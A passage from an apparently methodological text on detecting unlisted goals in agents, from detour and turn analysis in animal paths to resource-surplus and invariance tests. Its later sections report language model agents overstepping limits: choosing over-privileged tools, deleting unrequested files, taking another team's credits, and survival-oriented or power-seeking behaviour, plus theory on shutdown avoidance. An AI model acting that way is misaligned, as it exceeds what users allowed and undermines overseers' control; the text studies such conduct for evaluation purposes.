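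Detours are stronger evidence of a missing goal if they lead to the same place from different starts. An agent that always starts from the same place might repeatedly enter a street because of a confusing junction or an error in its map, but these explanations are less likely if it reaches the street from several directions. Varying the start also helped in the robot experiment, where a wish to protect one's clothes from coffee looked like a wish to protect the laptop when the robot started in some positions but not in others.

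To find out how much of a detour a particular place X explains, the analyst can split the excess cost into three parts:

- the steps wasted between the start and X;
- the steps wasted between X and the end;
- the unavoidable extra cost of going through X.

Suppose an agent takes 24 steps to reach a destination 10 steps away. On the way it passes through a place X, which is 9 steps from the start and 13 from the destination. The shortest route through X takes 22 steps, so visiting X accounts for 12 of the 14 extra steps, and the agent wasted only two. An agent that passed through X by accident would probably have wasted more steps before or after it.

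The analyst risks choosing X to fit the path. The farthest point of almost any detour will account for most of its extra length, even if the agent was lost. To avoid this, the analyst can choose X from half of the runs and test it on the other half.

### Subgoals

In *inverse planning*, the analyst infers an agent's goal by working out which goal would make the observed path a sensible plan. To explain a detour, the analyst can extend the goal model with a *subgoal*, a place the agent visits before its final destination.

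Under the route-based rule, the extended model gives probability only to routes that pass through the subgoal and keeps their relative probabilities the same. If the original model gave those routes a total probability of 5%, each becomes 20 times as probable.

In the example with 20 side streets, the agent visited one street on 8 of 40 journeys, so if visiting it was a subgoal, the agent had that subgoal on only some journeys. In the best-fitting model, the agent has the subgoal on about 16% of journeys and wanders at random on the others. This model makes the 40 detours about 270 times as probable as noise alone does. But the analyst didn't know beforehand which street to consider, and giving each of the 20 equal weight reduces the ratio to about 13, which is moderately strong evidence for a subgoal.

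An analyst could also give each journey its own subgoal, but in a Bayesian calculation this explains the detours no better than noise does. The right street makes each path 20 times as probable, but it had only a one in 20 chance of being the subgoal, so the two factors cancel. A subgoal does better than noise only if it recurs across journeys.

The order of visits can reveal a subgoal even if the agent never takes a detour. Suppose an agent visits both A and B on each of eight runs, and always visits A first even though both orders are equally short. If it had no preference, the chance of it using the same order on all eight runs would be 0.8%. Perhaps A contains something that the agent needs at B. A count of visits would not show this preference for A first, because the agent visits both places every time.

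### The change-point test

To measure a detour, the analyst needs a destination. Biologists who follow wild animals often don't know the destination, so they look for turns instead. Byrne, Noser and colleagues introduced the *change-point test* for this purpose in *How did they get there from here?* (2009), where they tried it on artificial paths and on the paths of baboons and chimpanzees. de Raad (2012), in *Travel Routes and Spatial Abilities in Wild Chacma Baboons (Papio ursinus)*, illustrates the procedure in detail:

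1. Divide the recorded path into steps, each with a length and a direction.
2. Start at the end of the path and work backward. Take the last k steps, beginning with k = 1, and the q steps before them, where q is a number chosen in advance.
3. Measure the straight-line distance covered by each of the two groups of steps, and by both groups together. If the path is straight, the two separate distances add up to the joint distance. If it turns, they add up to more.
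4. Shuffle the order of the k + q steps many times. The joint distance stays the same, but the separate distances change. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which they add up to at least as much as on the real path.
5. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, mark a change point and start again from there. Otherwise, increase k by one.
6. After marking all the change points, look up what the animal did or found at each one.

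For example, suppose an animal takes five equal steps north and then five steps east, and the analyst uses q = 5 and a threshold of 1%. When the later group is the last three steps, the p-value is 20%. With four steps it is 4.8%, and with five it is 0.8%, which is below the threshold. With five steps, the two groups meet at the corner, and their separate distances add up to 10 steps, compared with a joint distance of 7.1.

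Working backward suits the test's aim of finding where an animal began to head for a place. The test's main advantage for an analyst looking for an unlisted goal is that it requires no list of possible destinations before the last step.

But the result depends heavily on q. On one day's route of a baboon group, de Raad found 3 change points with q = 2, 10 with q = 4 and 17 with q = 6. She also tried a method based on the angles between successive steps, which found about twice as many change points over the whole study. Only 2.2% of the change points were common to both methods. An analyst should therefore choose the method and q before looking at what lies near the turns.

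### What baboons, gibbons and chimpanzees do at turns

Noser and Byrne (2014), in *Change point analysis of travel routes reveals novel insights into foraging strategies*, applied the test to a group of about 25 chacma baboons in South Africa. They followed the group from dawn to dusk on 35 days in two dry seasons and recorded its position every five minutes. With q = 6 and a 1% threshold, they found 222 change points, or about six a day.

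The baboons were feeding on fruit at 32.4% of these change points. To see whether that was more than chance, Noser and Byrne checked the behavior at the same number of random points along the same routes. Fruit feeding was about twice as common at the change points. This supports the idea that turns can reveal goals, since the analysis showed that fruit was important without assuming it.

But at 29.3% of the change points the baboons were just moving. Many of these points lay near car tracks, valleys or changes in slope, and Noser and Byrne think that the baboons used such landmarks to adjust their course. They rejected several other explanations:

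- Calls from neighboring groups were no more common at change points than at random points.
- The next fruit stop was on average 1.3 km away, whereas in the plain even the treetops were visible from at most about 300 meters.
- Few of these turns were in places where the baboons ate fruit, so a failure to find food there could not explain most of them.

The evidence for landmarks is weaker because it comes from maps of the change points, not a comparison with random points. Still, a turn clearly need not mark a goal. After one of these turns, the next change point was at a fruit stop 43% of the time, about three times as often as for random points, so some of the turns may have been corrections on the way to a goal.

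The test can also miss a goal. The baboons visited at least one water hole every day, but they were no more likely to be drinking at a change point than at a random point. They often drank quickly and continued in the same direction, because the water lay on the way to something else. Noser and Byrne had found earlier that the group sped up and traveled especially straight before reaching water, so speed and straightness may reveal goals that the test misses. *Can concurrent speed and directness of travel indicate purposeful encounter* used the two measures together to classify the foods of yellow baboons in Tanzania as sought out or found by chance.

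The result for gibbons was simpler. In *Gibbon travel paths are goal oriented* (2011), Asensio, Brockelman and colleagues found that gibbons mostly changed direction at preferred fruit trees. According to Noser and Byrne's summary, few turns occurred without an obvious change in behavior, and the gibbons seemed to travel in straight lines between fruit trees. The baboons' fruit was scarcer and farther apart, and most of it lay at the far end of the day's journey, where they turned back toward their sleeping site. The same statistic can therefore work well for one agent and only moderately well for another with similar goals, depending on where the resources are.

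de Raad and Hill (2019), in *Topological spatial representation in wild chacma baboons (Papio ursinus)*, studied another baboon group for 234 full days and found 1,058 change points. They treated every change point as a travel goal, which Noser and Byrne's results make doubtful. They also mapped the routes that the baboons used repeatedly, and about 90% of the intersections lay within 50 meters of a change point. That figure is less impressive than it seems. If 1,058 points were scattered at random over the group's home range of 12.4 square kilometers, about half of all locations would be that close to one, and the share would be higher still along the routes that the baboons actually used.

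They also examined 34 places that the baboons had approached at least 15 times, and found that the baboons came to most of them from only a few directions. Detours with different starting points may therefore converge on the same last stretch of path. If so, they are not independent evidence that the agent wanted to reach the place where that path ends.

Once an analyst has found the turns, a regression can help explain them. For *Taï chimpanzees change their travel direction for rare feeding trees* (2016), Ban, Boesch and colleagues followed five female chimpanzees for 275 days and recorded every tree in which they ate fruit. The chimpanzees were more likely to change direction for trees of rarer species and for fruit with more fat. The presence of other chimpanzees had no detectable effect. Ban and colleagues call the approach exploratory because it is hard to know what a foraging animal's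 goal is. Their data covered only trees where the chimpanzees ate, so the analysis could rank the attractions of fruit trees but not discover a goal unrelated to fruit.

To use turns in a predictive check, the analyst should compare turns on the real path with turns on paths simulated from the fitted goal model, as well as with random points on the real path. Random points show how often the agent would be near fruit anyway, but they don't account for turns that the listed goals already require. In a maze, for example, the walls force an agent to turn many times on the way to any destination. The analyst can run the change-point test with the same q on the real and simulated paths, then compare the share of turns near a feature that the listed goals ignore.

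### Faster methods for finding turns

Sensors can now record an animal's heading many times a second, which is too much data for some older methods. *Finding turning-points in ultra-high-resolution animal movement data* (Potts, Börger and colleagues, 2018) presents a fast algorithm that finds turns by sliding a window along the record. The user has to choose the width of the window and the smallest angle that counts as a turn.

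Alharbi, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient statistical inference of turning points in animal movement data*, removed both choices. In their model, each measured heading is the animal's true direction plus noise, and the true direction stays constant between turns. The algorithm chooses the set of turns with the best fit after subtracting a penalty for each turn. In the basic version, the penalty is log n for a record of n headings, so an extra turn must improve the log-likelihood by more than log n. One version treats successive errors as independent but uses a larger penalty if they are correlated, and another models the correlation directly.

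The two versions can process a million headings in three and seven seconds, respectively. On simulated paths with turns of at least 30 degrees, they found nearly all the turns when the noise had a standard deviation below about 15 degrees and was not strongly correlated. They generally did better than the sliding window.

Turning points are harder to identify in real paths. For one Arabian oryx, the version with independent errors found 137 turns and the other version found 315. All the methods detected the most obvious turns but differed on the small ones, and nobody knows how many turns the oryx decided to make. The assumption that paths are made of straight segments may also fail where wind or terrain makes an animal follow a curve.

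These algorithms would save the analyst from choosing q for a simulated agent that moves freely in a plane. They are less suited to an agent on a grid, because such an agent has only four headings and has to alternate between two of them to travel diagonally. The change-point test is less affected by this because it compares groups of steps.

### Stopping and returning

An agent may also reveal a goal by staying somewhere or coming back. *Dwell time* is the time the agent spends within a chosen distance of a place. A *revisit* is a return to within that distance after the agent has gone at least some larger distance away. If the two distances were the same, an agent hovering at the edge of the area could produce dozens of revisits.

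Dwell time can reveal goals that turns don't, such as a charging point on a straight road. If waiting counts as a step, long stops are very improbable under a goal of taking few steps. At the true k of 0.90 from the three-route example, adding a ten-step stop makes a journey about 8,100 times less probable. But if the simulated agent has no option to wait, the model gives every stop a probability of zero, and the check will fail for a reason unrelated to goals.

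Revisits need a simulated baseline even more than stops do, because aimless movement produces many of them. In 100 steps, an agent that steps left or right at random returns to its starting point about seven times on average, while one that takes 60% of its steps toward one side returns only about four times. A high count could therefore mean that the agent keeps coming back for something or that it is moving aimlessly.

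The number of visits to a place is best kept separate from their length. If an agent spends 300 steps at one place in a single run, it might only have got stuck in a corner, as trained agents sometimes do. If it spends 60 steps there in each of five runs, after a different approach each time, the stops are much harder to explain as getting stuck. The total dwell time is the same, but the analyst has five independent observations instead of one. A shuffling test of dwell time should therefore shuffle whole runs or whole visits, because shuffling single steps would treat each step of a long stop as a separate decision to be there.

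## Resource acquisition and keeping options open

A long stop at a charging point could mean the agent likes being there or wants the charge for something else. Energy, money and access are useful for so many goals that a single statistic measuring how much of them an agent acquires might detect many goals missing from the candidate list.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some means are useful for most goals. Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012, both to predict what very capable AI systems would do. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources. An analyst who checks a goal model does the reverse and infers a goal from the agent's acquisition of resources. This inference is weaker than the prediction because resources are usually useful for the listed goals too.

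### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim about options. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there. The agent always acts optimally and cares only about its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way make no difference.

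If the four end states have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest, so the best one is on the right for three quarters of reward functions. The result doesn't depend on independence, because 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the end states put the highest on the right.

The general theorem uses this second way of counting. Suppose relabeling the states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller. The theorem requires a finite environment, an optimal agent, no discounting of future rewards, and two sets that share no states with each other or with the remaining outcomes. With independent rewards, an agent that cared only about the next step would be equally likely to turn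 left or right.

Being shut down is often a single end state, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents accumulate resources, and the theorem doesn't show it. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

The three-quarters figure is the share of goals that favor the larger branch, not how often a single agent chooses it. An optimal agent with a fixed goal makes the same choice every time it reaches the same fork, so 200 visits to one fork reveal little more than one visit. To use the theorem, the analyst needs many forks with different end states. If the agent's goal gives those end states unrelated values, the agent should choose the larger branch at about 24 of 32 forks. That count would be 2.8 standard deviations above the prediction of a model that expects 16.

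But not every model of an indifferent agent predicts 16. An agent with no preference among the four end states goes right 75% of the time under the route-based rule and 50% of the time under the fork-by-fork rule. An analyst who uses the route-based rule would find no surplus at these forks even if the agent had a strong unlisted goal. Wrongly using the fork-by-fork rule could show a surplus for an agent that has no preference.

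### Measures of options and resources

The simplest measure of an agent's options is the number of states it can reach within some number of steps. Turner and colleagues use the *average attainable value* instead, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of (V*(s) − R(s)).

Here V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor. The calculation leaves out R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it.

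*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as a channel capacity,

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the later observation S′, and p(a) is the probability of each action. The maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose among them at random, the mutual information would be close to zero, but the empowerment is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the agent has two distinct choices.

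For the fork, the three measures give the following values once the agent has taken a branch.

| Measure | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| End states within reach | 1 | 3 |
| Average attainable value, with independent rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment over the end states, in nats | 0 | 1.10 |

These measures describe what the agent could do from a position, so the analyst has to compute how much the agent's actions changed them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits an agent that reacts to its surroundings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to language models.

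All three measures depend on how the analyst divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favor Dreamland. If the states in Dreamland are much alike, a sensible agent would treat them as one, and the count would be misleading. An analyst should therefore merge states that differ only trivially, though which differences are trivial depends on the goal.

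With a software agent, the analyst can count permissions, budget or computing time directly. *CreepScope* (2026) counts the permissions an agent still holds but no longer needs at each step of a task, then sums the counts. It separates permissions the agent has finished using from those it never needed. In scripted replays of 12 workflows, the total averaged 26 when all the task's permissions were granted at the start and 13 when each was granted when first needed. Withdrawing each permission after its step reduced the total to zero.

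The agent made no choices in these replays, so the differences came entirely from the rules for granting permissions. People also often grant more permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excess permissions. To learn about an agent's goals, the analyst should count only what the agent requested, took or declined to give back.

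### Calculating the surplus

Thorstad cites an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that only wants to open chests also collects keys, so the statistic has to be the *surplus* rather than the total, meaning the amount the agent acquires beyond what the fitted goals predict.

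Suppose a similar agent makes 60 runs in mazes with two chests and eight keys, and each key opens one chest. It picks up 4.0 keys per run on average, which is 2.0 more than it can use. Some of the extra keys may have been in its path, so the analyst simulates the fitted goal model, in which the agent wants to open the chests in few steps. The simulated agent picks up 3.1 keys per run, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

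surplus = 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9 keys per run

standard error = 1.2/√60 = 0.155

The surplus is 5.8 standard errors, before allowing for uncertainty about the fitted parameters. This surplus probably understates the agent's interest in keys. Detours for keys lower the fitted rationality parameter, so the simulated agent wanders more and picks up more keys by accident. If the analyst instead fitted the parameter to mazes with no spare keys and the simulated agent then picked up 2.6 keys, the surplus would be 1.4 keys.

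A cautious agent acquires more than it expects to need. Suppose a task needs 20 hours of computing time on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and each missing hour is nine times as bad for the agent as each unused hour. The agent should then request enough to cover the need 90% of the time, which is about 25 hours if the need has a normal distribution, so the five spare hours are no sign of an unlisted goal. But if the analyst estimates how bad running short is for the agent from the same requests, caution can explain almost any amount. A request for 28 hours, for example, would fit an agent for which a missing hour is about 43 times as bad as an unused one.

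The surplus is easiest to interpret where the listed goals give no reason to acquire anything:

- **The agent already has all that the task can use.** A third key is useless with two chests, however cautious the agent is, provided it knows how many chests there are.
- **The task is finished.** The agent can no longer run short, so caution doesn't explain keeping the spare hours. Returning them has to be as easy as keeping them, because an agent that wants few steps would otherwise keep them to save effort.
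- **The listed goals favor the smaller branch.** Suppose the branch with more resources is two steps longer. At the k of 0.55 from the three-route example, a fork-by-fork agent takes it 25% of the time, or 10 times in 40. If the real agent takes it 20 times, the surplus is 3.7 standard deviations.

The last situation also shows how much the agent will give up to get the resources. An agent that accepts a two-step detour but not a six-step one values the resources less than an agent that accepts both.

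### How many goals would produce a surplus

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. In the fork, a penalty c for going right represents such drawbacks. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the share of reward functions that favor the right branch from 3/4 to 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

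| Cost of going right | Share of reward functions that favor it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A penalty equal to a quarter of the range of rewards removes the tendency completely. The penalty also depends on the goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and for that agent gathering resources would just delay the delivery.

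Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires favor options that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one per day, and each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If it cares only about which prize it gets, there is a 90% chance that it prefers one of the later prizes and so waits on the first day. But Gallow doesn't find the same tendency toward resources or survival. The same reasoning favors Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ends the game and surviving the roulette leads to another choice. Because an agent can seek options without seeking resources, or the reverse, the two need separate statistics.

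*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It describes an agent's position by the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the possibilities in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

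Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict every such choice. For example, there might be four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better in the first position, where it is certain to get what it wants, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that is happy with only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. An analyst who recorded only spare batteries and backups would look for the first kind of agent and could miss the second.

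Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less when the agent is one of many with limited influence. Agents in most experiments are closer to the second case.

Thorstad's main objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show which goals it is likely to have. Training does not produce goals at random, and an agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the others. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that wants to follow its instructions might never take spare resources, even if it also has an unlisted goal that those resources would help it achieve.

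The critics are right that the theorem gives no probability that a real agent will seek resources. The surplus can still be worth measuring, because the analyst only needs a fair share of the plausible missing goals to produce one. The goals it would miss fall mostly into three groups:

- *Local goals*, such as the preference for quiet streets, which extra resources hardly serve.
- *Cheap goals*, which the agent can achieve with what it already has. An agent that wants to leave a short message for a later version of itself may need nothing more than permission to write a file.
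- *Goals that are soon satisfied*, such as delivering the milk.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence against a missing goal than the check's power might suggest. Suppose half of the plausible missing goals call for acquisition, and the check has 90% power against those and 5% against the rest. A pass would then lower the probability of a missing goal from 20% to only about 12%, whereas a check with 90% power against all of them would lower it to about 3%.

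### Experiments with language model agents

Researchers have recently measured resource and influence seeking in language model agents, but often without asking how much the task required. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world with energy sources, where all the models behaved in survival-oriented ways without being told to survive. An agent with almost any goal would need energy there, so the behavior reveals little about which goal it has. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks in six categories, to successive training stages of one model. Other language models judge whether each response shows instrumental convergence, but they don't measure how much the agent acquired or needed.

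Studies of permissions more directly compare the privileges an agent uses with those its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests in which agents could choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose the more privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and to use higher privileges only as a last resort.

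These rates are high, but an agent may not know which tool has more privileges. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by adding privilege labels to the tools. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that had a measurable rate of it, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. An agent that wanted more privileges could have used the labels to find them, so the result points to ignorance or carelessness rather than an unlisted goal.

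The analyst also has to decide whether to tell the agent what it may do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that complete a harmless task but also take actions nobody asked for, such as deleting extra files. Stating the permitted scope in the prompt spoils the measurement, because the agent can follow that statement without working out the task's limits itself. Removing the statement raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A test of whether an agent acquires more resources than it needs could fail in the same way if the prompt stated how much the agent needed.

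*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Seven models each administered a Linux system for 10 tasks in a row, 10 times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. The conditions varied whether the prompt threatened to terminate a model that failed too many tests, and whether it warned that someone would review the model's work for shortcuts. A language model judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks and resource acquisition in 0.87%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51 power-seeking flags.

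As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues told one model to acquire extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the judge detects blatant power-seeking, but little evidence that it would detect small surpluses. Their method calls for measuring the gap between what an agent acquires and what it needs, but the results they report are rates of yes-or-no judgments. They also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary administrator rights where using them is standard practice, which reduces false alarms but could also hide a mild preference for extra access.

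Power-seeking was more common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) than in those that took five or fewer (1.0%). Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities, which may explain part of the difference. Some cases were misunderstandings. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a list of upcoming tasks and started on them without being asked. An analyst who took this for a wish for more influence would misjudge what the agent thought its task was.

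*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) has the best controls. It tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's credits to cover a budget shortfall and running a job under an account with a higher quota. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

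Each task came in eight versions. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, whereas telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In two other versions, the agent had permission to use the shortcut, but the shortcut helped with the task in only one of them. The reported differences imply that agents used the helpful shortcut in 17 of 210 runs and the useless one in 1.

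Of these tests, the useless shortcut comes closest to measuring a surplus, because the assigned task gives the agent no reason to use it. A rate of 1 in 210 suggests that these models rarely take resources or influence for their own sake in short tasks. The other cases look more like excessive commitment to the assigned task. When safe savings left one budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 broke the rules by transferring credits from another team, but it took exactly 500, so its surplus was zero.

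Researchers could extend this test by varying the shortfall and letting the agent choose how much to transfer. If it took 200 credits for a shortfall of 200 and 800 for a shortfall of 800, the assigned task would explain the amounts. If it regularly took 300 more than it needed, even when it knew the exact shortfall and nothing could go wrong later, the analyst would have a reason to look for another goal. Researchers could also give some agents a second goal that requires credits, while keeping the assigned task the same, to find out how large a surplus the test can detect.

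## Responses to changes that should not matter

In an *invariance test*, the analyst changes something that none of the listed goals depends on, then sees whether the agent's behavior changes. If it does, something is wrong with every listed goal model, and the analyst can find this out without naming the missing goal. The test requires much less information than most checks on a goal model, which need a prediction of what the agent should do, usually from simulating it. For example, to judge whether an agent took 300 credits too many, the analyst has to know how many its task required.

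### What every listed goal ignores

A goal model predicts an agent's choices from the rewards of outcomes, the effects of actions (the *dynamics*) and what the agent knows. Suppose that some variable affects none of these under any listed goal. Then every listed goal model gives each action the same probability whatever the variable's value:

P(action | situation, variable) = P(action | situation).

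If a variable doesn't matter under any listed goal, the candidate set predicts the same behavior at each of its values, and fitting the rationality parameter or the posterior over those goals can't change that. If the analyst also sets the variable at random, the features that the fit has matched can't predict the difference in behavior between its values, so R² is zero and the fit doesn't constrain any part of the statistic.

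The procedure has five steps.

1. For each listed goal, write down the variables that have no effect on its rewards, on the dynamics or on the agent's relevant knowledge.
2. Keep the variables that appear on every list.
3. Choose one of these that a plausible unlisted goal would depend on, and set it at random before each run.
4. Compare the agent's choices between the variable's values.
5. Shuffle the values among the runs to see how large a difference chance produces.

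Suppose the listed goals are to take few steps and to use quiet streets.

| Variable | Few steps | Quiet streets | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one branch | Depends on it | Ignores it | No |
| Time of day | Ignores it | Depends on it, because traffic varies | No |
| Charging point switched on or off | Ignores it | Ignores it | Yes |
| Color of the road signs | Ignores it | Ignores it | Yes, but few goals would depend on it |

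Analysts can easily overlook what the agent knows. If charging points are usually on direct roads, an agent with an incomplete map might turn toward one just to save steps. The analyst should therefore tell the agent the length of both branches, or use a road network it already knows.

### A coin toss and a shuffle

Suppose an agent makes 200 journeys through a fork with two equally long branches, one of which has a charging point. The analyst switches the charging point on for 100 journeys, chosen at random, and off for the other 100. The agent takes the charging branch 62 times when the point is on and 45 times when it is off.

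The difference is 17 percentage points. The agent took the charging branch on 53.5% of all journeys, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.535 × 0.465 × 2/100), or 7.1 points. The difference is therefore about 2.4 standard errors.

A *permutation test* gives a p-value without this approximation. The analyst keeps the 200 choices as they are, shuffles the "on" and "off" labels among them, and recalculates the difference. After B shuffles, the p-value is

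p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + B).

Here about 2.3% of all possible shuffles give a difference of 17 points or more in either direction, so p is about 0.023. The formula adds ones to count the real labeling as one of the possibilities. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same formula to test whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers.

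The test is exact because the analyst assigned the labels at random. If the charging point makes no difference, the real labeling is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. A 5% test therefore raises false alarms at most 5% of the time, however many journeys there are. The agent's choices don't have to be independent of one another, but the shuffles have to follow the original randomization. If the analyst set the charging point once per day, for example, the shuffle has to relabel whole days, not single journeys.

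*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability that a language model gives to a test's questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the test should not systematically give the published order a higher probability, so a clearly higher probability suggests that the test was in its training data.

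A permutation test is also a kind of posterior predictive check. Forastiere, Mealli and Miratrix (2015), in *Posterior Predictive p-values with Fisher Randomization Tests in Noncompliance Settings*, explain that Rubin showed this in 1984 for Fisher's randomization tests. The simulated data are what the analyst would have seen if the coin tosses had come out differently and the variable had no effect. The analyst knows the probabilities of the coin tosses, so the test doesn't need a model of the agent's planning.

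The main cost is sample size. To detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time at an even fork, the analyst needs about 1,570 journeys with the charging point on and as many with it off. (An analyst who tries many variables also has to correct for the number of tests.)

### When changes cancel out

In the example, the analyst counted turns toward the charging point. An analyst with no goal in mind might count left turns instead. Suppose that when the charging point is off, the agent turns left half the time at every fork. When it is on, the agent turns left 90% of the time at half of the forks and 10% at the others, depending on where the charging point is. The overall share of left turns is 50% in both cases, so the average difference is zero.

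The *flip rate* is the share of matched decisions that differ between the two versions of a situation. Changes in opposite directions both add to it instead of cancelling. But a noisy agent can make different choices even in the same version, so the analyst has to run each version more than once.

| Two runs at the same fork | Probability that the choices differ |
|---|---|
| Both with charging off | 50% |
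| Both with charging on | 18% |
| One with charging off, one with charging on | 50% |

The flip rate between versions is 50%, and the average for identical reruns is 34%. The excess of 16 points is the square of 0.4, the change in probability at each fork. This is a general rule. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of turning left in the two versions, then

flip rate between versions − average flip rate of identical reruns = average of (p₁ − p₀)².

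Rerunning both versions is important because an analyst who reran only the version with charging off would compare 50% with 50% and find no difference. The procedure of Rauba and colleagues has this weakness. It compares the similarity between answers to the original and changed prompts with the similarity among answers to the original prompt alone. For the choices in the table, the two similarities would be equal.

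The excess grows with the square of the change in probability, so small changes are hard to detect. If every probability changes by 0.1, the flip rate rises by only one percentage point. When the analyst can predict the direction of the change, the average difference is a much better statistic.

To get a p-value for the excess, the analyst shuffles the labels among the runs at each fork. This can't work with one run per version, because swapping the labels of two choices doesn't affect whether they differ. One run per version is enough, however, to test the average difference. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) describes such a test for paired data, which multiplies each pair's difference by +1 or −1 at random.

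### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant changes affect how a language model moves through a maze. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw each maze as a grid of text symbols and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

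Arghal and colleagues changed each grid in four ways that kept its size, wall density and shortest path length the same: they reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, and swapped the start with the goal. An agent whose goal is to take few steps has no reason to do better or worse on the changed grid. None of the four changes significantly affected accuracy or success rate, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95. They concluded that the agent responds to information relevant to the task, not to incidental properties of the grid.

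That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the changes could have canceled out. An agent that prefers moving left will do well when the goal is on the left and badly on the mirror image of that grid. If the random grids have goals on the left and on the right equally often, the gains and losses balance, however strong the preference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used detects an imbalance between positive and negative differences, so it would miss the preference too. Accuracy also ignores preferences between equally short paths, since moves along either path count as correct. A better test would reflect the agent's moves along with the grid and compare the flip rate with that of identical reruns. Ten runs per grid are enough for this.

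A second set of tests is closer to the charging example. The prompt explained that keys open doors, but some grids contained a key and no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. It is hard to know how much of this is chance, because there were no runs on the same grids with the key removed. A non-optimal move might bring the agent closer to the key about half the time by chance, and only about 3% of moves were non-optimal.

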